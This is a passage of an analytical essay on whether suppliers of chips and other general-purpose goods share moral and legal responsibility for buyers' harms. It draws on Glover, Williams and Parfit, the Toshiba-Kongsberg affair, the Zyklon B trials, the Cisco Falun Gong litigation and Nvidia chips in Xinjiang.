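Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) separates two forms of the excuse, that someone else would do it and that one's own share is too small to matter. To test the second, he imagines a hundred hungry villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits come, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are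 as hungry as they were the week before. Glover answers that if it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act causes a hundredth of the harm. On this view, a seller whose chips make up a thousandth of a harmful project would be responsible for a thousandth of the harm.

Glover is more lenient about the claim that someone else would do it. He judges acts by their consequences, so if another person really would produce the same result, refusing has no value in itself. But he also counts side effects: a refusal may encourage others to refuse, and taking part may make a person readier to take part in something worse. On his view, Nvidia could sell if Huawei were a perfect substitute and Nvidia's example influenced nobody. The second condition is hard to meet for the most prominent company in the industry, though Huang would reply that refusing also has a bad side effect,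 because it gives Huawei more business.

People who think it matters who commits a wrong reject this approach. Glover discusses the line in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover thinks that refusing when it helps nobody puts one's own purity first. His critics respond that someone else's willingness to do wrong is no reason to do it oneself.

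Bernard Williams took the critics' side in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George, a young chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague points out that the job will otherwise go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will pursue the work more zealously. If only results count, George should obviously accept, since his family gains and the research goes more slowly.

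Williams objects that this answer makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. It also requires him to set aside a conviction he has built his life around because of how somebody else would behave. Williams therefore thinks a person may refuse even if refusing makes the result worse. Huang's case for selling to China resembles the colleague's advice, with Huawei as the more zealous chemist.

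Williams's argument gives Huang no reason to refuse, however, because Huang believes the sales are good. It gives a stronger reason to an Nvidia engineer who thinks they are dangerous, or to a supplier that condemns a developer's aims, as Musk once condemned Anthropic's. But it is doubtful whether a company can have integrity in Williams's sense, because its directors can replace its purposes at a board meeting and it has no life to build around them. Consequentialists also object that George puts his own integrity ahead of his children's welfare and the lives of anyone the faster research kills.

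In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made him worse off. Parfit concludes that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. If Nvidia and Huawei both equip a project that does harm, and either could have equipped it alone, neither is excused by the fact that the other's chips would have been enough.

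Parfit does give replaceability some weight. In another example, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and five are available. One of the five could instead save ten other people by herself. Parfit thinks she should save the ten, because the fifth person will take her place and the miners will still be rescued. So a substitute can release someone from a duty to help, but it is harder to say when a substitute excuses someone who helps to cause harm.

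Both gunmen fire. If Nvidia sells and Huawei is only ready to sell, only one company has supplied the project, and it is unclear whether Nvidia's sale is part of any set of acts. At present both companies sell, which looks more like the shooting. But both sell because neither can meet the demand, so Nvidia's chips add to the total, and Nvidia is already responsible for its part on an ordinary count of consequences. The philosopher Frank Jackson has also disputed the inference from a group's wrongdoing to that of its members, arguing that a group can act wrongly even if none of its members does.

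Glover gives the seller the best defence of the three, but only after all side effects are counted. Williams allows the seller to refuse but does not require it to. Parfit could condemn a sale even if it made no difference, provided the buyer's project did harm and the other supplier took part.

### Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union

A seller can easily claim that it was replaceable, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether this was true even years later. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the electronic controls. The machines could shape ship propellers very precisely, and more precise propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track.

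Western governments and Japan had agreed, through a body called CoCom, to keep such equipment from the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines to the Japanese government as a simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. When the affair became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

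There is some evidence that the Soviet Union could have made its submarines quieter without Toshiba Machine. Norwegian police found that firms in several other Western countries, including France, had also sold it advanced milling machines. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the Japanese machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow, had revealed how easily the US Navy could follow them. Much of a submarine's noise comes from its engines and pumps rather than its propeller.

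But the other firms had not necessarily sold machines as good as these, and CoCom's rules applied to them too. If they had been free to supply equivalent machines, Toshiba Machine and its customer would have had less reason to risk using false papers. A refusal would most likely have delayed the customer for an unknown time, and perhaps left it with less precise machines. In the formula, r was probably above zero and d is unknown.

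Toshiba Machine's defence would also have depended on other companies breaking the rules. Each Western firm could have said that the Soviet Union would otherwise buy from another, but this would have been true only because the others were willing to sell. Nvidia's H200 sales were different because they were legal and Huawei is not part of any agreement not to sell.

When sellers agree to refuse, each refusal achieves more. Patel pointed out to Huang that Huawei's chips are scarce partly because export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. If SMIC could buy those machines, Huawei could replace far more of the chips Nvidia withholds.

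## The Zyklon B trials after the Second World War

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz, where the SS used it to murder people in gas chambers. Nothing that AI suppliers or their customers do is morally comparable. The trial bears on the "selling shovels" argument because Zyklon B was a general-purpose product. Armies, shipping companies and public institutions used it to kill lice and other vermin, so the sellers' guilt depended on what they knew and what they controlled.

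### The charge and the evidence

Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Tesch & Stabenow. Karl Weinbacher was his deputy, and Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was the senior gassing technician. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the official account in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1947), the firm arranged supplies of gas, sent technicians to disinfect buildings, and taught soldiers and SS men to do this themselves. In a sworn statement in The National Archives' *Trial Bruno Tesch*, Tesch said that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe. It took the orders, and the manufacturers sent the gas straight to the customers.

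The prosecutor charged the three men with supplying gas for the killing of Allied nationals "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". His main witness, Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper at the firm, said that in autumn 1942 he had found a report that Tesch dictated after a business trip. According to the report, senior army officers told Tesch that burying the growing number of Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and that there was a proposal to kill them with prussic acid, the poison in Zyklon B. Tesch suggested releasing the gas in a closed space, as pest controllers did, and undertook to train the SS men.

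Two former stenographers supported parts of Sehm's account. Erna Biagini remembered a travel report saying that Zyklon B could kill people as well as vermin. Anna Uenzelmann said that Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that people were being killed with the gas, and that he seemed as shocked as she was. Her description is hard to reconcile with Sehm's claim that Tesch proposed the method, but in both accounts Tesch knew about the killing.

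The case against Weinbacher was much weaker, since no witness had heard him mention the killings. He ran the firm while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year, and the prosecutor argued that he could not have done so without reading the travel reports. The judge advocate, the lawyer who sums up the evidence for a military court, thought the prosecution's strongest argument was that a businessman like Tesch must have known every detail of his firm. Deliveries to Auschwitz had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944. The prosecution asked the court to infer that both men knew that so much gas could not all be for delousing.

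All three defendants denied knowing about the killings. Weinbacher's counsel added that it takes far less Zyklon B to kill people than to kill insects, so the murders would hardly have shown in the order books. If he was right, the size of the deliveries was weak evidence of what anyone knew. Tesch's counsel also relied on the general-purpose premise, arguing that selling a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if Tesch had known something about the killings.

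The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and acquitted Drosihn. Tesch's counsel then asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means without Tesch. The court sentenced both men to death, and the British authorities hanged them.

### Drosihn and power over supply

The court gave no reasons for its verdicts, so the rule it applied has to be inferred from the charge and the summing-up. The judge advocate told the court that it must be sure of three facts: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch & Stabenow had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew its purpose. For Drosihn, he also asked whether there was any evidence that he could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If Drosihn could not, he was not guilty, even if he knew how the SS used the gas.

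Drosihn had seen more of the camps than Weinbacher, who said he had never been inside one. Drosihn had inspected delousing chambers at Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück, and claimed to have told Tesch that he had seen things there contrary to human dignity. But he had no part in the firm's sales. The court may have acquitted him for that reason, or because the prosecutor had not proved that he knew about the gassing, and either ground would have been enough.

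Weinbacher's counsel complained that his client was only an employee, like Sehm and Biagini, whom nobody had prosecuted although they claimed to have known. The same condition distinguishes them, because Sehm and Biagini kept books and filed reports, whereas Weinbacher could accept or refuse orders in the firm's name. At a modern supplier, the condition would apply to the executives who approve sales rather than the technicians who service the product.

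Power over supply meant power over the firm's own deliveries. The judge advocate did not ask whether Tesch could have stopped the murders, or whether the SS could have found gas elsewhere. The resulting rule is that a seller who could withhold a product commits a crime by supplying it to a buyer they know will use it for a crime. Lawful use by other buyers is no defence. Tesch was convicted even though the SS did use some of the gas against lice.

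### The IG Farben acquittals

Two years later an American court, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, considered the same gas in its trial of managers from the chemical group IG Farben. Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, the company that marketed Zyklon B. Five of the eleven members of Degesch's board came from Farben's managing board, and three of those five were defendants: Heinrich Hoerlein, Carl Wurster and Wilhelm Mann, who chaired the Degesch board.

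The Nuernberg Military Tribunal accepted that Degesch had supplied large quantities of Zyklon B to the SS, which used it for mass murder. It acquitted the three men on this charge because the evidence did not show that they had "persuasive influence" over Degesch's management or significant knowledge of how its customers used the gas. The board met infrequently and received uninformative reports. Gerhard Peters, who managed Degesch, testified that an SS officer named Gerstein had told him about the extermination programme in the summer of 1943, after swearing him to secrecy on pain of death, and insisted that he had kept the secret.

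The tribunal also held that large shipments to concentration camps did not prove knowledge, because crowded camps with poor sanitation needed a lot of insecticide. BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* adds that sales did not rise significantly after the killings at Auschwitz began. BASF was once part of Farben and has an interest in the matter, but its claim fits what Weinbacher's counsel said about quantities.

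Despite these acquittals, the tribunal convicted thirteen of the Farben managers on other charges, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Lindner writes that those directly involved in building Farben's factory at Auschwitz received the harshest sentences.

Both courts considered knowledge and control, but the American judges were more reluctant to infer knowledge from deliveries. By their reasoning, the tonnage sent to Auschwitz would not have been enough to convict Weinbacher. The case against him also depended on his daily control of the office, which the Degesch board members lacked. A drawback of the American approach is that a director who receives dull reports and asks no questions is safer from conviction than one who investigates. Lepora and Goodin would also ask whether the directors could and should have found out more.

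The quantity sold is better evidence of what a seller knew when the buyer has no plausible lawful need for it. *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2024) describes how Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make both textiles and mustard gas. A Dutch appeals court found that Iraq had no factories that could have used it for textiles, inferred that van Anraat knew what it was for, and convicted him of complicity in war crimes. AI developers have lawful uses for enormous amounts of computing power, so a large order for chips proves very little about what the seller knows.

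### The acquittal of Gerhard Peters

Peters ran Degesch and admitted that Gerstein had told him about the killings, so he seemed to meet both conditions. German courts convicted him repeatedly and sentenced him to as much as six years. But JTA's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted* (1955) reports that a later court acquitted him for lack of "conclusive proof" that the SS had used his deliveries in the gas chambers. The judge thought Gerstein might have diverted them to a harmless use. In his confession, however, Gerstein did not claim to have diverted any of the regular shipments, and a former prisoner testified that ambulances with Red Cross markings took Degesch's tins to the gas chambers.

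Until 1953, German courts could have convicted Peters of helping with attempted murder even if his gas had never reached a victim. A change to the penal code that year removed that possibility, so his acquittal depended on whether his gas had contributed to a killing rather than on what he knew.

The result is hard to defend morally. For Lepora and Goodin, a potential contribution is enough for complicity. Someone who sends poison to people he knows to be murderers is no better if the tins happen to end up in a delousing room. But Peters's case shows how much proof a court may demand before it connects one seller's goods to one crime. A chip supplier could raise a similar doubt if a developer used computers from several suppliers and nobody could establish whose had trained a harmful model.

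### How later courts treated lawful uses

Modern lawyers cite the Tesch case as a source of the knowledge standard, under which a person is an accomplice if he knowingly gives substantial help to a crime. Opinio Juris' *Profiting from Atrocity* (2025) applies this standard to companies whose business enables war crimes. Hajdin considers the debate in customary international law largely settled in favour of knowledge. But the statute of the International Criminal Court requires a purpose of facilitating the crime in one rule on accomplices and knowledge in another, and American courts have used both tests.

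France follows the knowledge standard. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Criminal Law of Mass Crimes*, its highest court ruled in 2021 that prosecutors could pursue the cement maker Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity in Syria without showing that it shared the killers' intent. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that, if this standard prevails, companies will not be able to distance themselves from atrocities by citing commercial motives.

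In 2013 judges briefly gave more weight to lawful uses. The appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a general whose army had supplied the Bosnian Serb forces. It held that general help to an organisation with both lawful and unlawful activities is usually not enough to convict, and that the helper must have specifically directed that help towards the crimes. The legal scholar James Stewart objected that Tesch would have gone free under this test, since the SS also used Zyklon B against lice.

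Kevin Jon Heller disagreed in *The Specific-Direction Requirement Would Not Have Acquitted the Zyklon-B Defendants* (Opinio Juris, 2013). He argued that the SS had no lawful activities for Tesch to assist, and that Tesch had himself proposed the way to kill people with the gas. A commenter replied that another Nuremberg judgment had called some SS activities lawful. Heller's point about Tesch's proposal is stronger, but it doesn't explain why Weinbacher, who had proposed nothing, was convicted. Hajdin reports that the Yugoslavia tribunal itself abandoned the specific-direction test within a year.

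### Limits of the comparison with AI suppliers

The SS was murdering people while Tesch's firm filled its orders, whereas the harms people fear from frontier AI development are disputed, uncertain and mostly in the future. Training a more capable model is also generally not a crime, and a seller cannot be an accomplice if the buyer commits no crime.

Some military uses of AI fit the law of complicity more closely. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) use the recent Gaza conflict to argue that courts should adapt accessory liability to AI systems that support military decisions. Their argument concerns particular military operations, not AI development in general.

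The products also differ. Hajdin classes poison gas as a dangerous material and computer technology as a generic good. He thinks this distinction alone does not settle whether a sale is wrongful, which depends on weighing the harm against the social benefits of the trade. Chips do well by that test because most of their uses are harmless or valuable. But the use of Zyklon B to kill lice could not have excused knowingly supplying it for the gas chambers.

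AI suppliers also face a different kind of uncertainty. If Tesch had not known what was happening at Auschwitz, he could have found out, but a supplier can't learn from OpenAI or Anthropic whether superintelligence will end in disaster, because nobody knows. A supplier can still find out how a developer tests its models, whether the developer can contain them, and what has already gone wrong.

### Believing that a harm is probable

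Criminal law mostly does not punish a seller who thinks a buyer's project will probably do great harm but does not know that it will. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, describes an accomplice as someone who *intentionally* helps or encourages another person to commit a crime. Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is usually not enough. According to *The Problem of Risk*, the trial chamber in the International Criminal Court's first case held that the court's general rule on intent had "deliberately excluded" recklessness.

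One good reason for this restraint is that if suspicion were enough for a conviction, banks, landlords and hardware shops would turn away many innocent customers to protect themselves. But a seller can act wrongly without committing a crime. Most people would blame a man who lends his car to a friend he thinks is probably drunk, even if the friend gets home safely.

Under uncertainty, the two conditions from Hamburg become matters of degree. Instead of knowledge, the seller has an estimate of how likely the harm is. Instead of simply having power over supply, it can ask how much its own sale changes that likelihood:

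expected harm added by the sale = (probability with the sale − probability without it) × size of the harm

Suppose a supplier believes that a project has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and that refusing to sell would lower the chance to 9 percent. Selling then adds 10,000 expected deaths, which the supplier must weigh against the good the project may do. If a rival would immediately supply the same computers to the same developer, the sale adds no expected deaths, even though the chance of disaster is still 10 percent. If refusing would put a more reckless developer in the lead, selling might even reduce the danger.

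Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within one percentage point, and a supplier that wants the revenue is likely to choose ones that favor the sale. The calculation still rules out two easy arguments. A supplier cannot excuse itself just by saying that the harm is uncertain, because a small change in the chance of a very large harm can matter a great deal. Critics who only quote its boss's fears about AI have not shown that it bears heavy responsibility, because those fears concern the total risk, not the risk the sale adds.

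International law sometimes requires action against a harm that is only possible. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. As Law Times' *Responsibility of States for Genocide Crimes* explains, there was no evidence that Serbian authorities could clearly foresee the massacre, but they should have recognized the possibility and used their influence over the Bosnian Serb forces. The court did not find Serbia complicit in the genocide.

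That duty binds states under a treaty, and sellers of computers have no equivalent. Still, it separates two questions that disputes about suppliers often confuse: whether someone is guilty of helping with a wrong, and whether someone with influence should have used it against a serious danger. A supplier that thinks disaster is probable could use its influence without refusing to sell, for example by demanding an outside safety audit. The court ordered no reparations from Serbia because nobody had shown that its failure to act caused the massacre, but it held that Serbia had broken its duty by not trying to prevent the massacre.

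## Cisco and surveillance in China

Falun Gong practitioners accuse Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, of adapting its products to help the Chinese authorities find and persecute them. That would go further than Tesch & Stabenow, which sold the SS the same pesticide it sold to everyone else. A seller that adapts a product to the buyer's purpose can't say that the product is general-purpose. Cisco denies the accusation, and no court has tried the facts.

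### What the practitioners allege

Falun Gong is a religious movement that began in China in the early 1990s and had an estimated 70 to 100 million followers by 1999. That year the Communist Party began a campaign to suppress it. In May 2011 a group of practitioners and their relatives sued Cisco, its chief executive John Chambers and another executive in California. Judge Marsha Berzon set out their allegations in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

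According to the plaintiffs, the Party and the police wanted a national surveillance network, the Golden Shield, that would record Falun Gong practitioners' addresses, purchases, contacts and internet use. Chinese engineers could not yet build one, so the authorities turned to Western companies, and in 2001 they chose Cisco to submit the overall design. Cisco's engineers allegedly compiled a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity typical of practitioners, and added new ones in regular software upgrades. They also allegedly linked databases so that police anywhere in China could track a person from first detection, through detention and forced conversion, to surveillance after release. The plaintiffs say that Cisco trained police officers, and agents of the Party office in charge of the persecution, to use these systems.

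Much of the evidence about what Cisco knew concerns the word *douzheng*, the Party's term for its campaign, which the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle". According to the Taipei Times (2011), one marketing slide described the Golden Shield as aiming to "douzheng evil Falun Gong cult and other hostile elements". A Cisco software engineer allegedly called douzheng a major purpose of the software. In seven of the years between 2002 and 2010, shareholders also proposed resolutions about human rights abuses, so the company's directors almost certainly knew of the issue.

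### Cisco's answer

Cisco said in 2011 that it sold the same equipment in China as everywhere else and did not customise its products in any way that would help censorship or repression, according to a statement printed in CRN's *Lawsuit Alleges Cisco Helped China Target Dissidents*. *Cisco Refutes China Allegations* (2011) reports that the company also said its sales complied strictly with American regulations. Its general counsel, Mark Chandler, had told a congressional subcommittee much the same in February 2006, and a witness disputed it before the same subcommittee two months later, according to InformationWeek's *Cisco Accused Of Helping Chinese Police Track Dissidents*.

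A leaked Cisco presentation made the denial harder to believe because it listed technical training and maintenance among the help the company might give. Cisco disowned the slides and blamed them on a low-level engineer in China, and Chandler said one line in them had appalled him (eWeek's *Cisco Denies China Censorship Complicity*). The slides are evidence that somebody at Cisco was offering the police more than routers. They don't prove that Cisco wrote software to find Falun Gong practitioners, which is the most important allegation.

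Even if Cisco's statement is entirely true, it does not answer the charge that the company knew how Chinese police would use its equipment. A company can sell identical routers in Beijing and Boston and still know from the newspapers what the police in Beijing intend to do with them. For Lepora and Goodin, that knowledge could be enough to make the seller complicit, although a seller of standard routers would have a smaller part in the plan than one that wrote the signatures.

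### Fifteen years in court

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court for wrongs that violate international law. Charles Lee, the one American citizen among them, also sued the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims of torture sue anyone who "subjects" them to it.

A district judge dismissed the case in 2014, before either side had presented evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give them a remedy. The Ninth Circuit made the same assumption in July 2023, when it revived the claims against Cisco and Lee's claim against the executives. It held that the allegations were plausible and specific enough to go forward, but did not find that Cisco had done any of the things alleged.

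In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Cisco's appeal, but only on whether the two statutes allow suits for aiding and abetting, meaning helping someone else commit a wrong (reported by the law blog Religion Clause, 2026). The Court therefore did not agree to decide whether Cisco had adapted its products.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three on 23 June, according to Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) held that the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets courts hear certain cases but not create new rights to sue. Only Congress can create those, partly because suits about foreign atrocities affect foreign policy. Without a right to sue over the underlying violations, victims cannot sue anyone for aiding them. The Torture Victim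 Protection Act of 1991 does create a right to sue, but it does not mention aiding and abetting, and Barrett thought that a person who helps a torturer from a distance does not "subject" the victim to torture.

Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with that result on the 1991 statute but joined Justice Sonia Sotomayor in dissenting on the older one. Sotomayor pointed out that, before the Supreme Court, Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises liability for aiding torture and the other abuses alleged. Cisco had argued only that American courts should not hear such claims.

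### What counts as aiding and abetting

Berzon's opinion no longer supports a lawsuit, but it applies the international rules on accomplices to a technology supplier in unusual detail. Under those rules, an accomplice must give assistance that has a substantial effect on the wrong, and must have a guilty state of mind.

Assistance can take almost any form. A tribunal convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, of helping rebels in Sierra Leone commit atrocities. He had provided weapons, satellite phones and a guesthouse that was also used for peace negotiations. Berzon cited the case in rejecting Cisco's argument that the police could have used its tools lawfully. She accepted that the police used the Golden Shield for some ordinary work, but held that this did not make Cisco's alleged help with the persecution any less substantial.

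The plaintiffs said that the police could not have detected them without the Golden Shield. They also said that China had no equivalent technology at the time, which Berzon thought made Cisco's alleged help more significant. The argument that another seller would have stepped in is therefore legally relevant to how much effect a supplier's help had. That argument would have helped Cisco more if a Chinese company could have built the same system in 2001.

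Courts disagree about what state of mind makes someone an accomplice. Berzon required knowledge, which she defined to include awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that one's acts will assist a crime, even if one doesn't know which crime. Two other federal appeals courts require that the accomplice act with the purpose of making the crime easier. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* observed that the 2023 ruling deepened the split.

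Berzon added in a footnote that the allegations would probably meet the stricter test too. If the plaintiffs were right, Cisco had tailored its software, training and marketing to the Party's illegal goals, and would not have won the contracts otherwise. Her reasoning explains why tailoring matters. An engineer who tunes a filter to recognise Falun Gong images has to try to find Falun Gong practitioners, because a filter that misses them doesn't work, whereas a salesman who supplies ordinary routers to a police force can be indifferent to whom it arrests. The engineer may have nothing against practitioners and care only about his salary, but he has adopted part of the persecutor's aim as the goal of his own work.

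### Ordinary services and known misuse

The Supreme Court has twice in recent years ruled unanimously for companies that knew some customers were misusing an ordinary product. Both cases concerned American statutes rather than international law, and both ended before trial.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that imposes liability on anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The relatives said that the group had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that the companies knew this, and that the companies' algorithms had recommended the group's videos.

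Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had let the Islamic State use the same services as billions of other people, and their algorithms matched any content with any user likely to want it. Failing to remove a customer was not participation, at least where the companies had no duty to do so. Thomas did not require a strict link between the help and the attack, but more remote help called for more deliberate participation. He said a company could still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous.

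In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government argued that American gun makers were aiding illegal sales to traffickers who supplied the drug cartels. It alleged that the makers knew certain dealers broke the law, kept supplying them and refused to police their own distribution. Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that the makers sold to independent wholesalers rather than to the dealers, and that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. To be an accomplice, a merchant must take part in the crime and want it to succeed, so knowing that some buyers will misuse a product is not enough.

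Mexico also argued that the gun makers tailored some pistols to the cartels by giving them Spanish names, including one after the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Kagan answered that such guns also appeal to many law-abiding buyers. A feature that criminals like is weak evidence that the seller took part in their crimes if honest customers like it too, but a Falun Gong signature is useful only to someone looking for Falun Gong.

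Two older cases help show when a seller becomes a participant in a buyer's crime. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld an appeals court's decision to throw out the convictions of merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers. Three years later it upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order company that had supplied a country doctor with far more morphine than any medical need required. Morphine was a restricted drug, and the company had encouraged the large orders with discounts. It had designed nothing specially for the doctor, so tailoring is not the only way a seller can become a participant.

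If the allegations against Cisco are true, neither Twitter's defence nor the gun makers' applies to the company, because it built special tools for the persecutors and taught them to use those tools. If Cisco's own account is true, the company is much more like Twitter and the gun makers. Even then the resemblance is imperfect, because Cisco directly courted the Chinese police as a large customer rather than serving them as one account among billions.

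### Why the ruling leaves the moral question open

The Supreme Court decided who may create a right to sue. A judge could accept Barrett's whole opinion and still believe that Cisco had behaved atrociously, and the majority suggested that the political branches or other international actors might provide redress. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, criticizes the ruling for ending any effective examination of the claims under federal law. This also disadvantages Cisco, which denies the accusation and will now never get a verdict that clears it.

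Courts also have reasons unrelated to blame for not holding a company liable. Judge Morgan Christen, who dissented from part of the 2023 ruling, called the majority's analysis of aiding and abetting careful and said that she would join it in an appropriate case. She would still have dismissed the main claims, because holding Cisco liable meant finding that the Chinese government had broken international law, which would have consequences for relations between the United States and China. People making a moral judgment about Cisco don't have to weigh those consequences. In the cases about platforms and guns, the justices had to write a rule that would also apply to businesses such as telephone companies and hardware shops. It is sensible for such a rule to be lenient to merchants in general, but it will sometimes spare one who deserves blame.

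The suit also tested the idea that the law should set the limits on what companies sell. American regulations required a licence to export police batons, whips, helmets and shields, but not network equipment. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended licences for exporting crime-control equipment to China, but again did not include network equipment. Cisco argued that these rules struck a deliberate balance between trade and human rights, and that it was entitled to rely on them.

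Berzon replied that rules that do not cover network equipment cannot protect a company from other laws about how it sells that equipment. Her reply applies at least as well to the moral question. Leaving network equipment out of the rules might show that legislators had weighed the dangers of exporting routers in general and accepted them. It is hard to believe that they had also considered custom software for tracking a religious minority and decided to allow it. A seller can reasonably defer to a legislature that has settled a question, but it must judge for itself when the legislature never considered the question.

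### Intel and Nvidia chips in Xinjiang

In November 2020 Paul Mozur and Don Clark of the New York Times described a case in which the suppliers had apparently not adapted their products. Their article, summarised in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), concerned a computing centre near Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The Chinese company Sugon had built the centre's machines with Intel and Nvidia chips. The authorities used them to analyse surveillance footage in the region, where they were detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. The centre had run on American chips since it opened in 2016, and by 2019 newer ones had put it on the list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

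Both chip makers said they had been unaware of what they called misuse of their technology, but the newspaper also reported that Nvidia's promotional material had presented the Urumqi centre as a success story. The people who write such material seldom approve sales, and they could praise a customer's fast video analysis without knowing whom it was used to track. Still, Nvidia knew about the project it was advertising, and it could have asked who was running a surveillance centre in Xinjiang.

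How far a chip maker can plead ignorance depends on the date of each sale. In 2016 few outsiders knew how severe the repression in Xinjiang would become, so a chip maker could plausibly say that it saw only a server company with a contract for traffic cameras. By 2019 the detention camps were front-page news around the world. Ignorance became a weaker excuse with each order, and eventually came close to what Lepora and Goodin call culpable ignorance. The American government restricted exports to Sugon only in June 2019, citing national security, so most of the sales in question had needed no special permission.

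Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, a lawsuit against Intel or Nvidia would probably have failed. The chips were stock products, they reached the police through Sugon, and other people wrote the software that searched for faces. Morally, Intel and Nvidia are less to blame than Cisco would be if the allegations against it were true, but more to blame than a supplier with no reason to ask how its products would be used.

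The case also shows a weakness in using tailoring to judge a supplier's responsibility. In 2001 the police allegedly needed Cisco to write signatures for them. Today a police force can buy standard AI chips and do the tailoring itself, by training a system to recognise a face, a beard or a style of dress. The seller of those chips may help a persecution as much as a seller of custom filters, without adapting its product at all.

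### Tailoring in AI supply

Companies supply AI developers in ways that range from selling a stock chip to sending their own staff.

| Form of supply | What the supplier adapts | What it is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stock chip | Nothing | Who the first buyer is |
| Jointly designed chip | Circuits, to suit one developer's models | How those models will work, years ahead |
| Data centre for one developer | Site, power, cooling and network | The scale and timing of the developer's plans |
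| Engineers placed with the customer | The developer's own software | What the developer is building now |

In October 2025, Broadcom agreed to work with OpenAI to develop chips that OpenAI had designed. Amazon built a group of data centres called Project Rainier for Anthropic, and Anthropic has advised Amazon on the design of its Trainium chips. Nvidia's engineers work inside the AI laboratories.

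All of these except the stock chip are tailored to a buyer, but not necessarily to a wrongful use. If a tailor takes in a coat for a man he knows is a shoplifter, it fits nobody else, but it is still an ordinary coat. If he also sews large hidden pockets into the lining, he has adapted it to theft. Cisco's alleged signatures were like the pockets. A chip that runs OpenAI's models faster is more like the fitted coat, because it speeds up homework help and medical research as much as anything harmful.

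How much this excuses a supplier depends on what the critic objects to. If the critic objects that somebody might use a chatbot to plan a crime, the *Smith & Wesson* reasoning fits Broadcom well, because Broadcom has not adapted its chips to that crime. If the critic objects to the attempt to build superintelligence, adapting a chip to the buyer is no longer separate from adapting it to the alleged wrong. The disputed project is the developer's main business, and a chip designed to train its next model is designed for that project. Broadcom could still deny that the project is wrong, but it could not say that it had merely sold a general tool to a company that happened to use it for something objectionable.

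A data centre built for one developer is harder to classify, since most of the building would suit another tenant. A supplier could ask what it would have to change if the developer left. It is close to an ordinary landlord if a new tenant could move in within weeks, and closer to a partner if the network, cooling and financing all depend on one company's training plans. Even an ordinary landlord can't use Twitter's defence, because a supplier that negotiates for months with a customer worth billions of dollars a year is not treating it as one anonymous user among many.

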